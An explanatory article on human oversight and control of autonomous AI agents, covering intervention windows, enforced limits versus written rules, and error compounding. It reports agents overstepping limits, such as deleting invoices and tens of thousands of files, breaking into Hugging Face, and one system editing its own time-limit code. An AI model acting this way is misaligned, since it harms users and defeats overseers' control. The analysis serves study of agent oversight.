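# Overseeing autonomous AI agents when errors spread faster than people can correct them

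## From assistants that answer to agents that act

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, taking actions through software and observing the results. Most agents now in use rely on a large language model, the same kind of AI that produces a chatbot's replies. While a chatbot returns text, an agent can also run commands, send emails, edit files, change database records and spend money, sometimes over thousands of steps and with many copies running at once. Companies use agents mainly for programming, research and office work, and for narrow customer-facing jobs such as processing documents.

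The usual answer to the risk that such a system goes wrong is human oversight, which means watching what the system does, with the ability to change, stop or reverse it. Laws, company policies and product designs all rely on it. A growing number of researchers, lawyers and engineers argue that people cannot oversee agents this way because errors happen and spread faster than anyone can notice and correct them. They conclude that the safeguards have to be built into the software. Whether they are right depends on time, volume and reversibility, which differ a great deal from one use of agents to the next.

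### How an agent works

The language model is only one part of an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes a loop of three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through the available tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Here, "plan" means that the model produces text setting out a next step, and "observe" means that surrounding software feeds the result back to the model as further input.

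That surrounding software is the harness. It turns the model's output into real operations, returns the results, and can include checkpoints where a run waits for a person's approval. A tool is any program or service the model can use through the harness, such as a search engine, an email account or a company database, and each use is a tool call. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adds another component, the environment, which includes the files, websites and systems the agent can reach. Anthropic points out that the same agent has different data access, and different stakes, on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

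Nobody writes down an AI agent's sequence of steps in advance. Older office automation runs a fixed series of programs, which an engineer can inspect before switching it on. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the steps an agent takes its execution path, and they have seen paths range from a handful of steps to thousands. An agent given the same task twice may follow different paths. Each step also feeds later ones, so a wrong figure that the agent picks up at step two can still affect step forty.

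### One request, two systems

Suppose an employee of an online shop types "clean up old customer records". (The shop and its numbers are invented.)

A chatbot replies with text. It might suggest treating customers as old after three years without an order, and offer a database command to delete them. No record changes until an employee reads the command, copies it, opens the database and runs it. At each step, she may notice that the command would also delete customers whose five-year warranties are still running. If she misses this, she still deletes the records herself, at her own pace.

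An agent with access to the database starts by listing the tables. It finds a three-year cut-off in an old planning document and counts 11,400 customers who fall outside it. It tries to delete them, but the database rejects the command because invoices still refer to those customers. The agent then deletes the invoices, followed by the customers, and reports that the clean-up is complete. The run might take two minutes. No software malfunctioned, but the employee's request didn't specify what "old" meant or whether cleaning up meant deleting or archiving, so the agent decided both.

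In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) describe this as delegating discretion as well as action. The user also lets the agent judge how to do the task, and failures arise when the goal, plan and execution don't match. Better agents fail this way less often, though Passi and Singh expect some failures to remain. In an example from Anthropic, an agent filing travel receipts has a hotel charge rejected and pauses to ask whether it should look up the company's expense policy. A similar pause when the delete command was rejected would have saved the shop's invoices.

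Passi and Singh identify four points where a person can intervene. Before the run, the employee can define "old", and an administrator can give the agent a database account that cannot delete. At the planning stage, the employee can read and change the plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that shows the user the whole plan for approval before it acts. During the run, the harness can hold the delete command until she approves it, or she can follow the steps on screen and press stop. Afterwards, she can check the result, read the log and restore a backup, if there is one. Nobody has to design these points for the chatbot, because nothing happens without her.

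### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish "control" from "oversight", which writers on AI policy often treat as the same thing. They start from research on company boards, in which control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", while oversight means watching over other people's activities without doing the work oneself. For AI systems, they define control as operational safeguards that work before or during the system's action, and oversight as safeguards that work after the action, or at the level of policy and governance, or both. They call the two together supervision.

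In the shop, the database account without delete rights is a form of control, and so is requiring a manager to approve each delete command. A manager who reads the log on Friday exercises oversight, as does the board when it adopts a rule on how long to keep customer data. Manheim and Homewood also class anomaly detection, such as an alarm that sounds when deletions pass 500 an hour, as oversight, because it only alerts people. The alarm prevents further deletions only if someone can then halt the run, and halting is control. They conclude that any oversight intended to prevent harm ultimately depends on control.

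They concede that the label can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. A factory line with a human inspector can be seen as either a machine under outside oversight or a single system that includes a person. Partly for that reason, the broader everyday sense of "oversight" is hard to displace. Reid and colleagues define it as keeping agent activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene, which includes much of what Manheim and Homewood call control. The broad sense suits the argument about agents, which concerns the person who watches and steps in, whether her role is classed as oversight or control. The narrower distinction is still useful as a test. When a company describes a system as "under human oversight", one can ask what would stop the next action. If nothing would, the arrangement may help the company learn from the harm, but it will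 not prevent it.

Timing also matters because oversight fails in different ways before, during and after an action. Before a run, people configure and instruct the agent, which Passi and Singh call steering. This requires foresight, because the employee has to think of the five-year warranties before anything has drawn her attention to them. During a run, people monitor the agent and have to work out which details matter while its plan is still changing. Manheim and Homewood note that human involvement fails whenever harm arrives before a person can understand and react. Their example is fuel injection in a car engine, which runs too fast for anyone to oversee live, so engineers set its limits beforehand.

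People audit an agent's work after a run. This works well when they can find the error and easily reverse it, as when a bank spots a fraud in time to cancel the payment. But finding the error can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh recount a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to check the steps would have had to read 7,230 words.

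### Written rules and enforced limits

Whatever its timing, a safeguard also needs something to make it hold. Soft compliance is oversight that relies on people or models following written policies, warnings and instructions, with nothing that enforces them. A company's usage policy for AI belongs here, and so does the line under a chatbot's reply that advises users to check the output. So does a sentence in an agent's instructions that forbids it to delete invoices. An enforced limit is a restriction that software outside the model applies to every action, whatever the model's output. For the shop, the two might look like this:

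| When | Soft compliance | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The agent's instructions include "archive, never delete" | The agent's database account has no right to delete |
| During the run | A staff guideline asks people to keep an eye on agents at work | The harness holds every deletion until a person approves it |
| After the run | The agent's report ends with a reminder to review the changes | The database logs every command and keeps deleted records for 30 days |

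The approval gate in the middle row is a mixed case. Software enforces the wait, but the quality of the decision depends on the person who makes it.

Claude Code has both instructions and enforced permissions. Users can put standing instructions in a file that the program loads at the start of every conversation, but Anthropic says the model treats this file as "context, not enforced configuration". Users can also set permission rules that allow an action, block it or require confirmation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself applies these rules, and the instructions cannot change what it allows. Kaptein and colleagues describe the difference in terms of probability: instructing an agent never to email customer data without approval makes such an email less likely, while withholding email permission makes it impossible.

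Some limits only appear to be enforced. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 case in which the company Sakana AI was testing a system to automate scientific research. The researchers had set a time limit on each experiment. When experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment run faster. The limit was implemented in software, but the agent had access to that code, so the limit was about as binding as a written request.

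Logs do not block anything, but they count as an enforced measure when software records every action automatically, because an auditor then does not have to rely on the agent's own account of its work. In *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure*, Mushahwar and Wagner (2026), lawyers who handle data breaches, find this kind of evidence missing. At a legal technology fair, one of them asked a vendor under a "Responsible AI" banner how its product enforced its data policies. The representative showed a read-only PDF of an ethics charter and a static list of user logins. The example illustrates soft compliance being sold as something stronger, though one booth proves little about an industry.

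Soft compliance was reasonable as long as people carried out every action. A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, so "check the output" was sensible advice, and the reader served as a safeguard even where nobody had designed one. People also limited the rate of damage, since even a careless employee can paste only so many commands in an hour. This protection was imperfect, because people sometimes paste commands without reading them, but regulators relied on it too. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe that frameworks like the Act assume static systems whose effects always pass through human users, and they argue that agents break this assumption by definition.

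When the system itself acts, checking the output comes too late. In the shop, the output would be a report on deletions that have already happened. The report may also look correct even if the agent made a mistake. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's final numbers fell within the accepted range, so the researchers would have accepted them if they had checked only the output. When the team went back through the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to match the group's average.

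Instructions to the model also matter more than before, because there may be no person to step in if the model breaks them. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine and told it to make a profit. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. Models have improved a good deal since and can be expected to follow instructions more faithfully, which makes breaches rarer but still possible.

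Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. These pauses are useful, but they come from training, which doesn't guarantee that Claude will pause at the step that matters.

It is hard to say how far organisations have moved beyond soft compliance. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an industry survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their governance of agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of the agents they had deployed. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them means less than it seems to. The second figure matters more, because oversight that relies on people watching cannot work for unmonitored agents. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) says the missing piece is a way to turn "a control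 objective written in a PDF" into a decision that software makes at every action.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on people to correct agents comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent's error can do its harm before people respond.
2. Errors grow over the steps of a run, or spread to other agents and systems.
3. Some of the harm cannot be undone.
4. People cannot catch the errors by reviewing actions in advance, at the volume agents produce.

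Human correction therefore cannot be the main safeguard, and limits have to be built into the systems.

*Governing at Machine Speed* argues that a process that needs a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act cannot intervene within 27 seconds, and calls this "an architectural impossibility". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by over 30 countries, makes a milder claim, which Reid and colleagues summarise as people having fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. Reid and colleagues themselves stress that a failure can cascade through a system of agents, and that a flaw in one agent's specification recurs in every copy. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that rolling a system back requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Kaptein and colleagues note that a fleet of agents generates more approval requests than people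 can meaningfully review. People who face too many requests also start to ignore them.

A person can correct an agent's error by refusing the action beforehand, interrupting it, or repairing the damage. Refusal fails if there are too many actions to read, interruption fails if the harm happens before she can step in, and repair fails if the harm is permanent. As an error grows and spreads, it does more damage and all three become less likely to work.

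The argument therefore holds only if speed, permanence and volume occur in the same deployment. If the shop could easily restore every deleted record the next morning, a slow reaction would do little harm. If its agent asked for only two approvals a day, someone could read both properly, and the agent's speed would hardly matter. A fast failure at one company and an irreversible failure at another do not prove that human correction fails at either.

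Each premise is also a matter of degree. Harm can take seconds or weeks to arrive, and harm described as irreversible can often be undone with some effort or loss. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and described two common patterns of use: internal agents whose output a person or an automatic test can check, and customer-facing agents with a narrow scope and strict guardrails. Outside programming, they found few companies that had deliberately connected several agents. All four premises apply much less to an agent that drafts code for review than to one with write access to a live payments system. Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses, such as a text adventure game, may need neither oversight nor control.

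This conclusion rules out human correction only as the main safeguard, so people still have plenty to do. Passi and Singh hold that human oversight of agents will always be necessary, and object mainly to assigning it to a single user who lacks the means to do it. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one step that a well-designed system uses selectively. People also have to set the limits that the system enforces. Someone at the shop has to decide that an agent may archive customer records but not delete them. She can get that wrong too, but she can at least decide without time pressure, before a delete command is waiting for her approval.

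## The time available to intervene

Whether people can stop an agent's error before it does its harm depends on two lengths of time. The intervention window runs from the start of the error until its harm is done. The response time is how long people take to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act to stop it. If the response time is longer than the window, people can only repair the damage.

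An agent's speed affects how long people have to intervene, but the time they need to respond varies just as widely. Someone who already knows what to do can press a stop button within a second or two, while someone who must first find out which of several programs is at fault may need an hour.

### Harm as rate multiplied by time

If an error does harm at a steady rate, the harm that people fail to prevent is roughly:

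*harm before the stop ≈ rate of harm × response time*

The harm done before people intervene cannot exceed the total harm the error would do if nobody stopped it. Sometimes the harm starts some time after the error. Only the response time beyond that delay then adds to the harm, so a warning that people read early enough can prevent the harm entirely.

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* retold the account, which rests on the developer's word, and the original post is no longer online. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), a Ukrainian report, the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last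 involved rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed those pointers and deleted what it found there. It deleted about 55,550 files in all, of which it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. Afterwards it told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

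The agent deleted about 468 working files a second. Suppose the developer had been watching and had needed 80 seconds to intervene: 30 to notice that the wrong files were disappearing, 30 to work out why, ten to decide what to do and ten to stop the program. By then the agent would have deleted about 37,500 files, and stopping it would have saved fewer than 11,000. To keep the loss below 1,000 files, the developer would have had to stop the agent in about two seconds.

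Eighty seconds is also a generous estimate, because after ten successful tasks the developer had little reason to watch the eleventh. The calculation assumes that every file is equally valuable and that the rate is constant, and neither assumption is quite right. The deletion also destroyed the stored versions in the project's Git repository, which a programmer would normally use to restore lost files. Whether a stop after 80 seconds would have saved those versions depends on when the deletion reached them.

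A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, traces a deletion that reportedly took only 103 seconds to a clean-up script the agent had written itself. The script explains the speed, because a language model needs time to write out each step, but a script it starts can carry out thousands of operations without further planning.

This case supports the premise better than the 27-second figure in *Governing at Machine Speed*. That figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which timed attackers moving from one part of a victim's network to another. Because attackers have good reason to outrun defenders, their speed is weak evidence of how fast an agent does harm through an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a folder.

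### Wiener's two time scales

Concern about having too little time to intervene is much older than AI agents. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*, raised it in a lecture in December 1959 and published the argument in *Science* the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes many people as trusting machines because people built them and could therefore always interfere. Wiener replied that people may be able to understand a machine in principle but still understand it too late. Even a working brake can't prevent a crash if the driver senses the danger only after the car has hit the wall.

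Wiener also saw that the ability to stop a machine is of little use without information. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can no longer sense where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned while reading. In both examples, noticing, understanding and deciding take longer than acting.

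Wiener concluded that people should make sure they have given a machine the purpose they really want before starting it, if it will be too fast and irrevocable to interrupt. Like the modern argument, this puts the work of oversight before the run. But it relies on getting the purpose right, whereas an enforced limit is supposed to hold even when the purpose is wrong. The developer who lost 48,218 files had stated the purpose correctly, including the instruction to leave the originals alone, but this did not prevent the loss.

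Wiener had little evidence. His main example was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. This showed that machines could surprise their makers, but not that anyone had failed to stop one in time.

### Market events shorter than a reaction

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that people lose the ability to intervene in trading at very short time scales. They searched stock price records from January 2006 to February 2011, accurate to a thousandth of a second, for sudden crashes and spikes. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an earlier version of the study, defines these events as a price moving in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. The team found 18,520 of them, roughly 14 per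 trading day. In one, a share lost 14% of its price in 25 milliseconds.

The team estimated that in many activities a person needs about one second to notice a cue and physically react. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to see that her king is in checkmate. The events became far more common below these thresholds, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasting 900 to 1,000. Their sizes also stopped following the statistical pattern that fits longer price movements. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. In their model, very fast algorithms have to be simple, so many use the same few strategies and push the price in the same direction at once.

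The numbers do not prove that ultrafast computer trading caused the events. The University of Miami's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), attributed them to such trading and ruled out other factors. The team was more careful in the earlier version of the study, writing that other explanations might emerge and that testing them could require data on who had made each trade.

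Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found evidence for a competing explanation in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, which examined 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008 in the shares of large American companies. In nearly 60% of them, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%, and in more than 40%, a single order was enough to meet the 0.8% criterion. A person could have placed such an order. The data were accurate only to the second, which is a real weakness in a study of events this short.

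In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) then used finer data on 100 heavily traded stocks and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from one day in January 2021, when 444 events hit American Airlines during a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet against a share rush to buy it back. Henrichs and colleagues think many of the events happen when traders cancel their standing offers and leave gaps, so the next order moves the price a long way. Both people and programs can cause such gaps.

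The dispute is about what starts the events. All three teams studied price movements that finish within about two seconds, too quickly for any supervisor to step in, whether a person or a program placed the first order. The objection therefore does not refute the premise, but the premise becomes a claim about the market's speed and does not depend on runaway algorithms.

The harm is harder to judge. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost reversed after one trade, while about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the price movement after dozens of trades. Many of these events were too brief for anyone to stop, but also too brief to matter much.

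### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error that ran for about 45 minutes. Forty-five minutes is a long time in trading, and people could have reacted many times over. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated why they hadn't stopped the error, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

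Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In the last days of July, staff installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned the function on. The old function was supposed to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares and had not retested the function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

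Over the 45 minutes, Knight made about 1,500 trades a second and lost about $10 million a minute. The loss per minute is only an average, because Knight's final loss depended on the prices at which it could sell the shares it had not meant to buy.

Knight had a chance to prevent all of it. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so anyone who followed up on the first email would have had almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

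Senior staff noticed at the opening of the market that a large volume of shares was piling up in an internal account. They could not tell where the shares came from, because that account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen made this harder. It raised no automatic alarms, did not show the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its reports were wrong. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router.

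The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. It was natural to suspect the new code, since the trouble had started on its first day in use, but removing it caused those servers to run the old function as well. The people in charge had noticed the error and had access to the machines, but their intervention increased the rate of harm.

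The fault at Knight therefore took far longer to understand than to notice. The SEC also criticised the firm for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting it five minutes after the opening would have limited the loss to about $50 million. Because even a response that fast would have been expensive, the SEC also faulted Knight for lacking a simple automatic control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

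Knight's router was ordinary software with no AI in it, so the case is evidence more about the people than about the machine. Agents could make people's task harder in one respect. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), a software reliability engineer, discusses companies that let agents respond first when a system breaks down. Hochstein expects agents to fix many faults, but worries that they will try to fix a complicated one and make it worse before any person joins in. The people who then arrive would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done to it, possibly while the agents were still trying to fix it.

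Hochstein made this forecast in reply to a more hopeful one from Boris Tane, who has started a company based on his idea. Tane proposes that agents handle routine alarms and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected. If that works, it will take less time to notice and understand a problem. An agent that read Knight's unread emails at 8:01 would have helped greatly. The two forecasts are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the agent calls for help before or after it starts changing things.

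### Four meanings of "machine speed"

"Machine speed" can refer to a single fast action, a high volume of actions, many agents working in parallel, or a slow error that nobody is watching. People run out of time for a different reason in each case.

When a single action causes the harm, there may be no time to intervene. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware (*Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). A single command can do this, leaving a person nothing to interrupt. Multiplying a rate by a time doesn't help in such cases, because the harm happens all at once.

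When harm comes from many small actions, stopping them partway can prevent the rest of it. None of Knight's 4 million trades was a disaster on its own, and the firm would have saved about $10 million for each minute sooner that staff responded. The 48,218 deletions fall between these two cases. Someone watching the disk would have seen a series of deletions they could interrupt, but someone approving the agent's actions might have seen only a single request to run a clean-up script.

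Agents working in parallel can be fast as a group even when each one is slow. If 60 agents answer customers' emails and each sends a reply every two minutes, a person could comfortably read along with any one of them, but together they send 30 replies a minute. A supervisor who checks each agent in turn for a minute gets back to the same one only after an hour. If one agent starts making a mistake at a random moment, it will send about 15 wrong replies over half an hour, on average, before she sees it. If all 60 make the same mistake, she will notice almost at once, but they will send another 30 wrong replies for every minute she spends understanding it.

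Some errors build up slowly. In March 2026 the American broadcaster CNBC published a report by Barbara Booth on "silent failure at scale", its term for small mistakes that accumulate over weeks or months because the system appears to be working. Its main example, as Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarises it, was a drinks manufacturer whose AI system did not recognise the company's new holiday labels and produced too many cans. According to Future Humanism, a website that retells the case, the system took the labels for defects and ordered extra production runs, and the surplus reached several hundred thousand cans before anyone noticed. The manufacturer is unnamed and the details are second-hand, so the example is weaker evidence than Knight's. Wiener had imagined nearly the same failure in 1960, in which a bottle factory told to maximise output bankrupts its owner, who learns six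 months too late that he should have stopped production.

Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Starbucks had dropped its AI system for counting milk, syrups and other supplies nine months after introducing it, following reports of inaccuracies. According to The Next Web, the system had reached 99% accuracy in controlled tests, but seasonal cups and packaging could require up to six weeks of retraining, and the developers sometimes learned of new items only when they were already on the shelves. People did notice the errors, but the delay came between their reports and the decision to stop, and faster reactions would not have shortened it.

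Some slow errors are easier to see than others. An essay from Hitachi, the Japanese industrial group, separates slow and visible risks from slow and opaque ones. Its example of a visible risk is the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer misleading advice, for which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The chatbot had been in service for months and the misinformation was in plain text, so the airline could have found it by reading. To find the error in the drinks factory, someone would have had to compare the number of cans produced with the number ordered. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was also slow by these standards. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, it ran for days and OpenAI had seen warning signs as early as May. People therefore had time to react but didn't pay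 enough attention.

### Where speed is the binding constraint

The same response can be far too slow for one error and much faster than necessary for another. If each error had done its harm at a steady rate, a response time of 80 seconds would have had these results:

| Failure | How long it ran | Share of the harm done after 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of 48,218 files | 103 seconds | 78% |
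| Knight Capital's router | about 45 minutes | 3% |
| Starbucks' stock counts | about nine months | under 0.001% |

Speed is the problem if even the best possible supervisor would act too late. Someone who is watching when the error starts, understands it immediately and has the authority to stop it might still need ten seconds. In the file deletion, almost 4,700 files would be gone by then. Ten seconds would be too slow to stop an ultrafast price movement or an agent that wipes a directory with one command. More staff, better training and clearer screens cannot help in these cases, so the company has to have protection in place before the action starts or be able to undo it.

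At Knight, the ideal supervisor would have held the loss to under $2 million. The router lost money quickly, but most of the $460 million loss built up while people tried to understand the fault with the router still connected. A rule that lets staff stop a system first and investigate later removes the slowest part of such a response. Stopping would also have disrupted customers who relied on Knight's router, which handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares. A firm can weigh that disruption far more calmly in advance than its staff can during an emergency.

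Slow errors spread faster than people can correct them only in a weak sense. Harm did occur before people responded, but they had weeks to respond. At the drinks factory, a person with a spreadsheet could have compared cans produced with cans ordered each week, and would probably have caught the surplus. But someone has to be given that job and keep doing it through all the weeks when the numbers match.

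Most uses of agents mix these cases. An agent that drafts a report over two days leaves plenty of time for correction, but if it runs a script that empties a folder, the files may be gone before anyone can intervene. The time available therefore depends on the individual action. To know whether its staff can intervene, a company has to ask which tools the agent can call, how much each call can change, and how quickly.

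## How errors build up within one agent's run

The argument's second premise is that errors grow. Researchers call this compounding when it happens over the steps of one agent's run. Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, proposes software that monitors agents and intervenes while they work, arguing that their errors "often compound across steps", but gives no measurements. The phrase covers two claims. The first is that a longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, which follows mostly from arithmetic. The second is that one mistake makes further mistakes more likely, which depends on the model and the task.

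### The chance of a clean run

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the outcome of one step does not affect the next, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance that a run of n steps contains no mistakes is then p multiplied by itself n times:

*chance of a clean run = p^n*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in only 37% of runs. At 99.9%, it does so in 90% of runs, but for 1,000 steps the rate falls back to 37%.

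*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from this formula than critics of language models, who often use it to argue that long runs are hopeless. The paper solves for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). If s is 50%, an agent that is right on 99% of steps reaches that level after 69 steps, and one that is right on 99.9% reaches it after 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up in a test of single steps, therefore allows a run ten times longer at the same success rate.

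In this model, every step carries the same risk of error, so doubling the number of steps doubles the average number of mistakes. Any mistake also ruins the run. In the invented online shop, though, a mistyped search would only delay the agent by a second, while misreading "old" would ruin the run.

### A half-life for agents

Steps are an awkward unit, because two agents can take very different numbers of steps to do the same task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by the time a person would need for them. The data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had found that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Its success rate then has a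 half-life:

*S(t) = 2^(−t/h)*

Here S(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The longest task the agent can do at a required success rate r is t = h × log₂(1/r), which comes from solving S(t) = r for t. The logarithm is 0.32 for an 80% success rate and 0.0145 for 99%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, the longest METR had measured by January 2026 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). With a five-hour horizon, an agent reaches 80% on tasks of up to about 1.6 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about four minutes.

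Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

*S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)*

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. A value below 1 means the risk per minute seems to fall as a task goes on, so agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, had earlier found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which also suggests a k below 1. The half-life model predicts a factor of about three, and a k of 0.6 predicts between six and seven.

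### What time horizons measure

A time horizon measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, and that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The experts have little background on each task, like a new employee or a freelancer. A supervisor therefore can't tell from a time horizon how long an agent will run, or how much time there will be to stop it.

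METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Taking a working week as 40 hours, the two formulas give these task lengths:

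| 50% horizon | Required success rate | Half-life model | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 80% | 1.6 hours | 45 minutes |
| 5 hours | 99% | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 40 hours | 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 40 hours | 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

These lengths are growing quickly. Using the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the same calculation gives less than two years.

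The 99% rows are extrapolations that the data barely support. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", noting that METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to distrust any smooth curve for short tasks. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take people two minutes. An agent may therefore be hardly more reliable on each five-minute piece of a half-hour job than on the whole job.

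Measurements of the longest tasks have problems too. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's previous set of tasks had only five that take people 16 hours or more. The November update added much longer ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the horizons in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that different assumptions change the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

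### Hard tasks and risky minutes

An agent's 50% success rate can combine tasks it always completes, tasks it never completes, and tasks it completes only sometimes. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the others. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

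Much of the failure therefore comes from tasks the agent cannot do, and can be explained without a build-up of small slips. This also gives a reason to doubt that risk falls during a run. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the other half. Then 25% of all runs fail in the first hour, 17% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and 10% of those still left fail in the third. The risk is constant for each task, but it seems to fall because the hard tasks drop out early.

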